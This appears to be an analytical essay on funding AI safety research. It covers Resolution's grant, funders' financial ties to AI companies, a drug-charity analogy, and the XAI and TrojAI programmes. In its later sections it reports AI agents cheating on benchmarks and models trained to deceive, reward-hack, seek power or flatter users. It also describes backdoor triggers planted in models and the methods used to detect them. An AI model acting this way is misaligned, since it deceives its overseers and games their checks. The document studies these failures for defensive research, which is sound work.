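Coefficient Giving has gone much further with Resolution, a new research organisation, for which it approved $160 million. It calls this its largest ever AI safety grant, and the amount is more than three times the budget of a typical Leap programme. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder for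 now.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at UK AISI, leads the new organisation, Resolution, and other founders come from AISI's alignment team and the research group Timaeus. In its launch post, Resolution said it planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. With 60 staff, the base grant alone would come to $1.8 million per person. Much of the grant will go on pay and computing. Resolution promises salaries well above academic and non-profit norms, but it can't match the equity AI companies give their staff.

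The grant supports work that is more independent of the companies in one respect, because Resolution has chosen research that needs less from them. It wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research, along with small and medium-sized experiments, and it rules out large training runs. Its founders argue that theory offers more ways to check whether an answer is right than improving test scores does. A mathematician can check a proof without an AI company's permission. The surviving part of ARIA's programme, which builds tools for proving software secure, has the same advantage.

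Theorists still have to show that their results apply to real models. A proof about how a certain kind of learning system behaves rests on assumptions, and whether a frontier model satisfies them depends partly on its weights and training. Medium-sized experiments can suggest an answer, but they may miss whatever changes with scale. A $160 million budget can pay for excellent researchers and many chips, but it does not oblige any company to let those researchers look inside its best model.

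According to Schmidt Sciences, leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models because of this imbalance, and academics are underused. Funders could accept this and pay the companies' own safety teams. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation took roughly this approach with a drug company, but it started from a very different bargaining position.

### Where the money comes from

Safety funders also depend financially on AI companies, and this dependence is likely to grow. Coefficient's founders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made their fortune from Facebook, and Smith reports that it has supplied most of the money Coefficient has given away. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that they moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.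 Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021.

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out three sources of charitable money:

- Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund, a company that it wholly owns.
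- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which Anthropic would match with about $53 billion more.
- The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the $83 offer price, though Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Without the founders' pledges, the total was about $156 billion at $95 a share. A few days later, the price was $87.64 and the total was $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion, well over the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. Most of the money may go to other causes, and little of it is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November.

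The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that much of its roughly $130 billion is paper wealth, held as a 26% stake in OpenAI. The foundation plans to pay for independent testing of AI models, under a programme led by one of OpenAI's co-founders. OpenAI itself has given $7.5 million to the British-led Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's £27 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

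Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A directed programme might therefore run short of money halfway through, perhaps because an accident or a new law had cut the companies' value just when people most wanted outside research. A funder might also avoid projects likely to produce bad news about the company whose shares it holds, even if nobody told it to.

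However, if AI companies become more valuable because their models become more powerful, safety funders will have the most money when there is most to study. The ties have also not stopped Coefficient from paying for scrutiny. It gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025 and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But Redwood's work on the Hugging Face hack concerned OpenAI, and an investigation of Anthropic paid for with Anthropic shares would be a harder test of whether the ties limit scrutiny.

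The Wellcome Trust, which founded Leap, once had the same problem. Henry Wellcome left it his drug company when he died in 1936, and for 50 years the company was its main asset. The trust started selling shares in 1986 and sold its remaining holding when Glaxo bought the company in 1995. AI donors could spread their money in the same way once they are free to sell. But Anthropic's fund has a reason to wait, because Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value.

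### How a charity bought its way into a drug company

A charity can get deep access to a private company's research, as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease in which a faulty protein, CFTR, lets sticky mucus build up in the lungs. Scientists found the gene in 1989, but drug companies saw little profit in a rare disease. By 1998, half of the people born with it could expect to die by the age of 32. Robert Beall, who ran the foundation, started phoning companies to offer them money, and only two called back, according to the foundation's own history.

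In 2000 it signed a contract with Aurora Biosciences, a San Diego company that could quickly test huge numbers of chemicals. Welch reported in the trade publication BioWorld that Aurora would get $30 million over five years for access to its technology and about 50 person-years of work. Aurora would get a further $16.9 million if two or three compounds won initial FDA approval. Aurora's shares rose 21% on the news.

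Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora the following year. It agreed a new contract with the foundation's research arm in 2004, worth $21 million over two years according to BioWorld. A copy with some figures blacked out appears in Vertex Pharmaceuticals' *Form 10-Q/A* (2011). Vertex kept charge of the research, but the foundation got a good deal for its money:

- **A say in the work.** The foundation held half the seats on a research committee that met at least every three months. Vertex had the deciding vote on most matters, but could not materially change the goals or cut staffing below the agreed level without the foundation's consent.
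- **Independent checks.** The foundation could have an outside laboratory test up to two leading compounds from each line of research and report the results to it directly. It could also send in accountants once a year.
- **Confidential access.** Vertex had to show the chemical structures to the foundation's chemistry advisers, who promised to keep them secret.
- **A way out.** The foundation could end the contract in mid-2005 on 60 days' notice.
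- **Protection if Vertex lost interest.** If Vertex later stopped reasonable work on a line of research for more than 180 days in a row, the foundation could get an exclusive worldwide licence to develop the compounds itself, for a payment that the public copy leaves out.
- **A share of sales.** Royalties started at 4% and rose with sales.

Two approaches competed for the money. "Correctors" would help more of the faulty protein reach the cell's surface, and "potentiators" would make the protein already there work better. In 2005 Vertex prioritised potentiators, with the foundation's agreement, and chose a compound that later became ivacaftor. Amendments to the contract then moved money towards whichever compounds looked most promising, much as a programme director would.

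The FDA approved ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, in 2012. Doctors measure lung function by how much air a patient can force out in one second, as a percentage of the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. *A Systematic Review of the Clinical Efficacy and Safety of CFTR Modulators* pools two trials with 213 patients who had one particular mutation. Ivacaftor raised their lung function by 10.8 points more than placebo did, but only about one patient in 25 has that mutation. The first drug combination for people with two copies of the most common mutation raised lung function by only 3.4 points. *The impact of FDA and EMA regulatory decision-making process* reports that a later three-drug combination raised it by 13.8 points after four weeks in a trial of 403 people with one copy.

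The foundation also profited. It had put about $150 million into the work, and in 2014 it sold its royalties for $3.3 billion, 22 times as much. It later announced the sale of its remaining share for $575 million, with a possible $75 million to follow. It spends the proceeds on more research and care.

Until it sold its royalties on ivacaftor, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation gained from a high price that its own patients and their insurers had to pay. Fidler, in *CF Foundation Cashes Out on Kalydeco in $3.3B Sale to Royalty Pharma*, notes that the drug cost about $300,000 per patient per year, and that chasing financial gains could conflict with a charity's duty to get drugs to patients quickly. A safety funder that holds AI shares has a similar conflict, but the foundation's royalties at least depended on a drug that worked, while AI shares can rise even if the models are unsafe.

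### What an AI company might want in return

The foundation offered more than money. Its former president, Campbell (2018), in *Proceedings of 2nd Annual Charles River World Congress*, credits a network of care centres, a patient registry, and laboratory tests that used lung cells from transplant patients, which researchers shared freely. At the time of the Aurora deal there were 114 care centres, and the foundation had its own network for early trials. A company would have found it very hard to test a cystic fibrosis drug without them.

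An AI safety funder can't rely on cash in the same way. The foundation's contract in 2000 was big enough to move Aurora's share price by a fifth, whereas Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, equals about 0.01% of Anthropic's value. Anthropic's share sale alone raised $81.3 billion, about 80 times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. A royalty would be no better, because most safety research produces no separate product to sell, and a share of the company's general revenue would tie the funder even more closely to the company's success.

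Credibility is probably the best thing a funder can offer a company. Customers and governments have reason to discount a company's investigation of itself, because the company has an interest in the result. OpenAI could have examined the Hugging Face hack alone, but it gave outsiders access. This suggests that companies will sometimes give access in exchange for an independent opinion, especially after something has gone wrong. The exchange works only if the outsiders are free to publish unfavourable findings.

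A funder could also offer work that a company can't easily do for itself. Outside researchers can write tests that the company's models haven't been trained on. They can compare models from several companies if each agrees, whereas rivals are unlikely to give one another access to their systems. They can also give away what they build, as the foundation's scientists did with their cell tests. A company might well let a team study a model's activations in return for a working lie detector.

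Safety funders and AI companies will find it hard to agree on secrecy. Vertex could show its chemical structures to a few advisers who promised silence, and patients lost little by not knowing them. An AI company might let vetted researchers work on its premises under similar terms, but if they found that a model was dangerous, their silence could do serious harm. The Vertex contract let each side publish its own findings after a delay, without the other's confidential information. A safety funder would need at least that right, and an AI company would have more reason than Vertex to resist, because the information it wanted to keep confidential might be that its model is dangerous.

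No AI company is likely to accept an equivalent of the 180-day clause. The cystic fibrosis compounds were one of several Vertex projects, and the company would lose rights only to compounds it had stopped developing. The weights of a frontier model are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and a copy could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A safety funder would therefore have little leverage over a company that changed its mind. The foundation could have taken the compounds to another developer if Vertex had abandoned them, but if an AI company ended access to its model halfway through a programme, the researchers would have only their notes and an open-weight model some months behind.

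## Disagreement about what counts as success in AI safety research

Even if an AI safety funder had the kind of access to an AI company that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had at Vertex, it would still have to decide what its teams should achieve with it. That decision was also easier for the foundation, because patients, doctors and the company all wanted a drug that improved lung function. AI safety researchers often can't agree on an equivalent goal, even when they accept the same experimental results.

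### One lie detector, three objections

A team might build a detector that reads a model's activations and catches 90% of the lies that researchers have trained the model to tell. One critic might think the detector addresses the wrong harm because terrorists using obedient models are a bigger danger than models that lie. Another might share the team's worry about deceptive models but think that limiting what models can do would reduce the danger more cheaply. A third might want this kind of detector but doubt that it works, because lies a model was trained to tell may look different in its activations from lies it tells without that training.

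Researchers can disagree about which harms matter most, which research would reduce them, and whether a given result is progress. More experiments could help show whether a lie detector catches lies that researchers did not plant, but they would do little to settle whether misuse is worse than deception.

Health funders also disagree about which harms matter most, since money spent on stillbirth can't go to malaria. But a charity largely settles this when it picks a disease, and the teams it hires then share a goal. Picking AI safety as a cause resolves much less of the disagreement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, many of whom thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. But the interviewer met more opposition to such standard views than expected, and found the field more divided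 on many important questions than an outsider might think. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common each view is, but a director would be hiring teams from this divided field.

### Two views of interpretability

Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, disagree about what their field is for. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the aim as to "fully understand how neural networks work", and counts it as progress when researchers find simpler and more faithful "circuits", small parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. On this view, a team that worked out exactly how a small model decides when to close a bracket would have succeeded, even though nobody would be safer yet. The hope is that this kind of understanding will later make it much easier to work out why a dangerous model behaves as it does.

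Google DeepMind's interpretability team has changed how it judges its work. Neel Nanda presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, over a year, the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it thinks must be solved for advanced AI to go well. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. For example, a proxy task might be to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model. A method would succeed if it found the goal more often than simply questioning the model did, even if nobody understood the model any better.

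A directed programme could easily write this second kind of success into a contract, but doing so could distort the research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that interpretability methods take extra resources to run, yet have to compete with less demanding methods that never look inside the model. It argues that the work that survives will be the work that wins this comparison rather than the work that produces understanding. One reader of the DeepMind team's post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and suggested that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, giving Newton and Darwin as examples. That may be true, but it doesn't help a funder distinguish researchers who will make such breakthroughs from those who won't.

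Researchers also disagree about which ambitious work is worth doing. In 2026 Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote online that jobs and funding discouraged ambition, and that he wished the typical safety researcher had much more of it. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because of what the people doing it could have worked on instead, and that its ambitions had probably made the research worse. Yet he was glad that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had pursued its own ambitious work. *Returning to ARC* says that ARC tries to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect and correct misalignment, and that the field undervalues such research.

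Braun listed some interpretability as ambitious work with high expected value, along with deep learning theory and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it means to be a rational agent). Shlegeris was not keen to encourage more of either kind of theory. They disagreed about how likely the work was to succeed and what the same people would otherwise have achieved, though neither challenged the other's facts. No experiment can settle this, because nobody can rerun the past decade with those researchers doing something else.

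Braun also noted that ambitious proposals are very hard to evaluate because they typically lack good short-term milestones. He thought this was probably true in any research field, and that Coefficient Giving was trying to overcome it. Wellcome Leap requires applicants to state milestones, so a funder that copied this requirement in a call for interpretability proposals would favour the pragmatic view before the director had considered which view was right.

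### How often safety researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much researchers disagree about proposals. They wanted to know whether AI models could judge safety research, so they had to find out how well people could. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme and had Claude Opus 4.6 infer the questions that might have prompted them. After discarding weak questions and adding some of their own, they had 45, and the model wrote three new proposals for each.

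Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, then judged the 135 proposals. Four of them read each set of three proposals, scored each one from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. A standard formula turns this into a more familiar measure. If two people's scores follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, the chance that they put two randomly chosen proposals in the same order is:

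P = ½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

A P of 0.53 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. By this measure, a funder could infer almost nothing about one researcher's score from another's.

Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgments. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. Those judgments matched other researchers' 68% of the time, but they made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

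Baig and colleagues built their test from this more reliable group. They kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about, and they labelled each pair with the proposal that researcher preferred. Each proposal could appear in at most ten pairs, and 92 pairs remained. To estimate how well an expert would do, they used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the label. These scores matched the labels 77% of the time. Because the pairs were unusually clear cases, this figure does not show how often safety researchers agree in general.

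The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. No other frontier model in the study did clearly better than guessing. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question well, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on that.

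Recordings of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21% they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success differently. But 37% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question. A funder could fix many of these problems by giving reviewers more time and better-written proposals.

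The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing each set of 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The researchers also sometimes judged work outside their specialism. Proposals written by a single model may be more alike than proposals from different people, which would make them harder to rank. A programme director who spent months on one topic would probably judge better, but two such directors might still choose differently.

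### Ten failures with agreed measures

Progress can be very fast where researchers have agreed on a measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open-weight models. Each behaviour had three to five public benchmarks. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one chip and shared the results.

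For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark results, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 63% but the geometric mean only 43%. If it made no progress on one benchmark, the whole score would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only on the easiest test.

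| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
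| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

The improvements also appeared on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early test on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. This training closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

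Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn for eight hours.

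Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest between human researchers and agents was uneven. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck. But a directed programme would also allow repeated attempts, and the study shows how easy these have become once there is a score to improve.

Progress depends on the choice of measure, though. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. Arcadia Impact had more trouble in the three case studies in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Its agents sometimes cheated brazenly, and the scores it asked them to raise often did not measure what the research question was about. Each run also produced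 a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled changes, which often gave researchers the wrong impression of what had happened.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports an earlier success on a narrower task. After 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 meant matching a model trained on correct answers. The researchers could use that scale because they had the correct answers. Chen and colleagues say that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

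Another worry is that agents will produce convincing research on questions that people can't check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving of Resolution co-wrote, argues that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned model is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Supervisors could miss the agents' errors on hard-to-check questions. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid this problem.

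If agents can find a good method within a day of getting a good set of tests, funders have less reason to pay several human teams to compete on the same tests. A programme director would then spend more of the job deciding what to test, which safety researchers disagree about.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Even a widely accepted safety benchmark may partly measure general capability. Richard Ren and colleagues raised this concern in a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general capability, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

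Scores on many AI safety tests closely followed models' general capabilities. For example, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions partly measures what the model knows. Scores on other tests did not, and on tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

Suppose that scores on a safety benchmark rise by ten points a year because models become more capable. A three-year programme paid by milestone could then meet a 30-point target without doing anything useful. Crediting the programme with that rise would be the same mistake as crediting a health programme with a fall in stillbirths that was already under way. Safety researchers can avoid the mistake more easily, by training two copies of one model, with and without the new method, and comparing them. Chen and colleagues did something similar. They measured each method against the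 original model and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

TASTE is a small recent test of the same worry. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, yet Baig and colleagues found that both were near chance at judging research proposals. So the benchmark does not seem to be just another test of general ability, although scores this close to chance would not correlate strongly with any other measure.

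Concerns about safety benchmarks also go beyond capability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend mapping what benchmarks can and cannot measure, which would be a useful first task for a directed programme because a team that leaves out whatever it can't measure may give the impression that it has covered everything.

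### Two programmes at the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation funds both disease research and AI safety, so we can compare how one funder describes success in each. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), its board chair, Bret Taylor, said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including early spending from a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience".

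The disease programme starts with Alzheimer's. It aims to map how the disease develops, find biomarkers for use in care and trials, and tailor treatments to patients more quickly, in some cases by finding new uses for approved drugs. It also plans to open up health data and look for neglected diseases that kill or disable many people.

Taylor wrote that the foundation's work on AI model safety aims to make AI systems "safer by default". The foundation will support independent testing, stronger industry standards, and basic research that helps to avoid safety problems or catch them early. Model safety is one of three parts of AI resilience, alongside protecting children who use AI and preparing for biological threats. These parts address such different harms that success with one would be little evidence of success with the others.

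Neither programme states a numerical endpoint, and a later recruitment post from the OpenAI Foundation doesn't add one. The post advertises for someone to lead the Alzheimer's work and help find ways to prevent and treat the disease, and for chiefs of staff to turn both strategies into programmes. The lack of a numerical endpoint is therefore not unique to AI safety, since not all health funders set one as Wellcome Leap habitually does.

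The foundation could fairly easily add a numerical target to its Alzheimer's programme. Leap already has one for the disease, and people agree that slower decline, which the lecanemab trial measured, is better for patients. No similar measure exists for "safer by default". The foundation could count the tests it paid for or the companies that adopted a standard, but these figures would describe its activity rather than how safe the models were.

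### Whether health reviewers agree any better

Health researchers are no better than AI safety researchers at agreeing on proposals. In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real grant applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about how good an application was. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on the research it proposed.

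The NIH had funded most of the applications at the first attempt, so they were a strong group, and reviewers would probably have agreed more if some had been obviously bad. The proposals in TASTE had also been through several rounds of selection. Together, the studies suggest that experts in both fields struggle to rank reasonable proposals, though neither shows that experts can't tell good research from nonsense. TASTE's 53% is therefore poor evidence that AI safety is unusual in this respect.

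*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues more broadly against the contrast. The essay is about whether AI could automate safety research, but much of it applies equally to funding. It argues that only the final goal, whether people can safely build superintelligent AI, is unusually hard to check. Reviewers can tell whether a safety paper is technically correct as easily as in other fields. They can see whether other researchers build on it, and whether a tool works under the assumptions of a particular line of research. Other fields also wait a long time for their final results. For example, nobody can train an AI system to research Alzheimer's by waiting to see whether each of its ideas cures the disease.

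Most of this is right, so a directed programme in AI safety could judge much of its own work, although safety researchers use fewer of the usual procedures. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field that trains, funds and publishes its own people largely outside established science, partly because some of them think there is too little time to write papers. But the NIH study suggests that more formal review would not produce much agreement about which projects to fund.

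In Alzheimer's research, which the essay compares with AI safety, trials can measure how patients fare. The lecanemab trial did not end the argument about amyloid, but it gave both sides a result about patients that they had to explain. AI safety has no true endpoint to observe, so Shlegeris and Braun may still disagree about interpretability in ten years. If no catastrophe has happened by then, each could fit its absence to his own view.

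Disagreement about what counts as success matters less inside a programme than outside it. A director can name the harm, state the assumptions about how it would happen and choose the tests, and a team that signs the contract accepts all three while the contract lasts. The team can then find out whether it has succeeded on those terms. But researchers who rejected the assumptions at the start would have little reason to count the result as progress, and the funder would have no figure comparable to a stillbirth rate to persuade them.

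## What earlier goal-directed AI research programmes achieved

Two completed US government programmes applied the ARPA model to problems close to AI safety. DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) tried to help people understand why AI systems act as they do. Its teams had to decide what counts as a successful explanation, which researchers still dispute. TrojAI, run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, looked for hidden triggers planted in models to make them misbehave on cue. Teams had to identify which models contained a trigger, and the organisers knew the answer because they had planted the triggers themselves.

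### What counts as a good explanation

DARPA's XAI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes its goal as AI systems that their users can understand and appropriately trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), David Gunning, who managed the programme in its early years, listed questions a user should be able to answer, such as "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" XAI's goal contained no number, unlike Leap's goal of halving stillbirths, so DARPA also had to pay for research on how to measure success.

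Developer teams from universities and companies built the systems. Some designed models with a simpler structure, some added explanations to neural networks, and others probed a finished model to build a simpler approximation of it. They worked on systems that make recommendations to an analyst and on systems that act autonomously under an operator's supervision. Another team reviewed the psychology of explanation and helped an evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, design a common testing framework, which the developers then used to study their own systems.

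DARPA told bidders in 2016 how it meant to judge explanations. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposed to measure:

- whether users found an explanation clear and useful
- whether they could predict what the system would do
- whether they made better decisions with its help
- whether they trusted it to the right degree
- whether they could find and correct its errors

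An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Trust is especially hard to interpret. In an invented example, users accept 90% of a system's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. When the system adds explanations, they accept 97% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Trust has risen, but users have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

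### What 12,700 participants showed

Matt Turek, who later managed the programme, summarised its results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. He counted 12,700 participants in the user studies, 10,800 of whom took part without supervision, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. This much user testing was unusual for the field. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later found that researchers who claim to have made AI explainable often don't test the claim on people.

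Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Interpreting an explanation also took effort, which could make users do worse. Users' preferences are therefore a poor surrogate for their performance. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. This is encouraging for safety, but a study that mostly tests easy cases could miss the benefit.

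Some of the programme's clearest numbers measured something other than understanding. One technique, developed at Berkeley, checks whether an image classifier is relying on the same kind of evidence as in training. It raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3% to 85.0%. The gain is useful, but the classifier could have become more accurate without anyone understanding it better. In another study, a system that detects collapsed lungs selected examples to explain its method to radiologists. The radiologists could predict the system's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. They had learned something about the system, but a doctor also needs to know when its answer is wrong.

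Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, one of the developer teams, report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that many AI agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain. They also found that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI worked and often held on to them. They concluded that explanations must be closely tailored to the situation, which makes it hard to reuse one study's results in another.

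Turek lists among his lessons that "measures can change over time". He gives no example, but users may well judge a system differently after working with it for a month. In most of his slides on evaluation, he looks ahead to the harder problem of judging decisions that have no right answer. He suggests comparing an AI system's choices with the range of choices that trusted human experts make. A funder could use this method where safety researchers disagree, but it would measure how closely the system resembles the experts, who may all be wrong.

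Researchers are still working on how to measure people's ability to predict an AI's behaviour. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the usual scoring method can mislead. In a game with dozens of possible moves, for example, someone who predicts the move the AI ranked second gets the same score as someone who predicts the move it ranked last. In a study with 69 participants, they used a measure that accounts for how wrong each prediction was.

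The original problem has changed too. Chatbots can now give a fluent reason for almost anything, so users may be satisfied with an explanation that has little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for an "overdue paradigm shift" in the field. DARPA has returned to the subject with AI Forge, which funds research on models' inner workings.

### A test with known answers

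TrojAI's problem is easier to define. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. Someone has altered it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian, but it would still pass an ordinary test that included no patches.

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, began the research in 2020 and extended it in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which four main research teams competed in rounds and outsiders could also enter. An independent test team led by the US standards agency, NIST, produced 19,264 models in 27 datasets, and about half the models contained triggers.

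In each round, NIST released some models with the answers so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept others hidden on its own computers. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran offline on the hidden models before publishing the scores. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their detectors to the hidden models by trial and error. To check for this, NIST held back a further set of models in most rounds.

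The first round, in 2020, had 1,000 models for training, 100 for the hidden test and 100 for the final check. A detector gave the probability that each model contained a trigger, and NIST calculated its average loss:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

A detector that always answered 50% would have a loss of 0.693. The target was a loss below half that, 0.3465, which a detector could reach by giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time. Five entries met the target on the hidden test. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), three of them also met it in the final check, and the best scored 0.225. With only 100 models, the margin of error was about ±0.1, so only the IceTorch team's two entries clearly beat the target.

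This precise measure led teams to spend a good deal of time adjusting their probabilities instead of getting better at finding triggers. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of containing a trigger has a loss of 2.3 on that model, and one that gives it a 99% chance has a loss of 4.6, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. In the second round, one entry from Indiana University ranked altered models above clean ones more often than not, but its average loss was 6.19, about nine times as bad as answering 50% for every model.

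IARPA later made this ranking ability the main measure. The new score, AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Indiana entry scored 0.71.

### From image classifiers to language models

Teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, but became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give one particular answer. It needs more computing power, but was probably the most successful approach in the contest. The table shows the best trigger-inversion result listed by Reese and colleagues for each of several selected rounds.

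| Type of model and date | Models released for training | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Text sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
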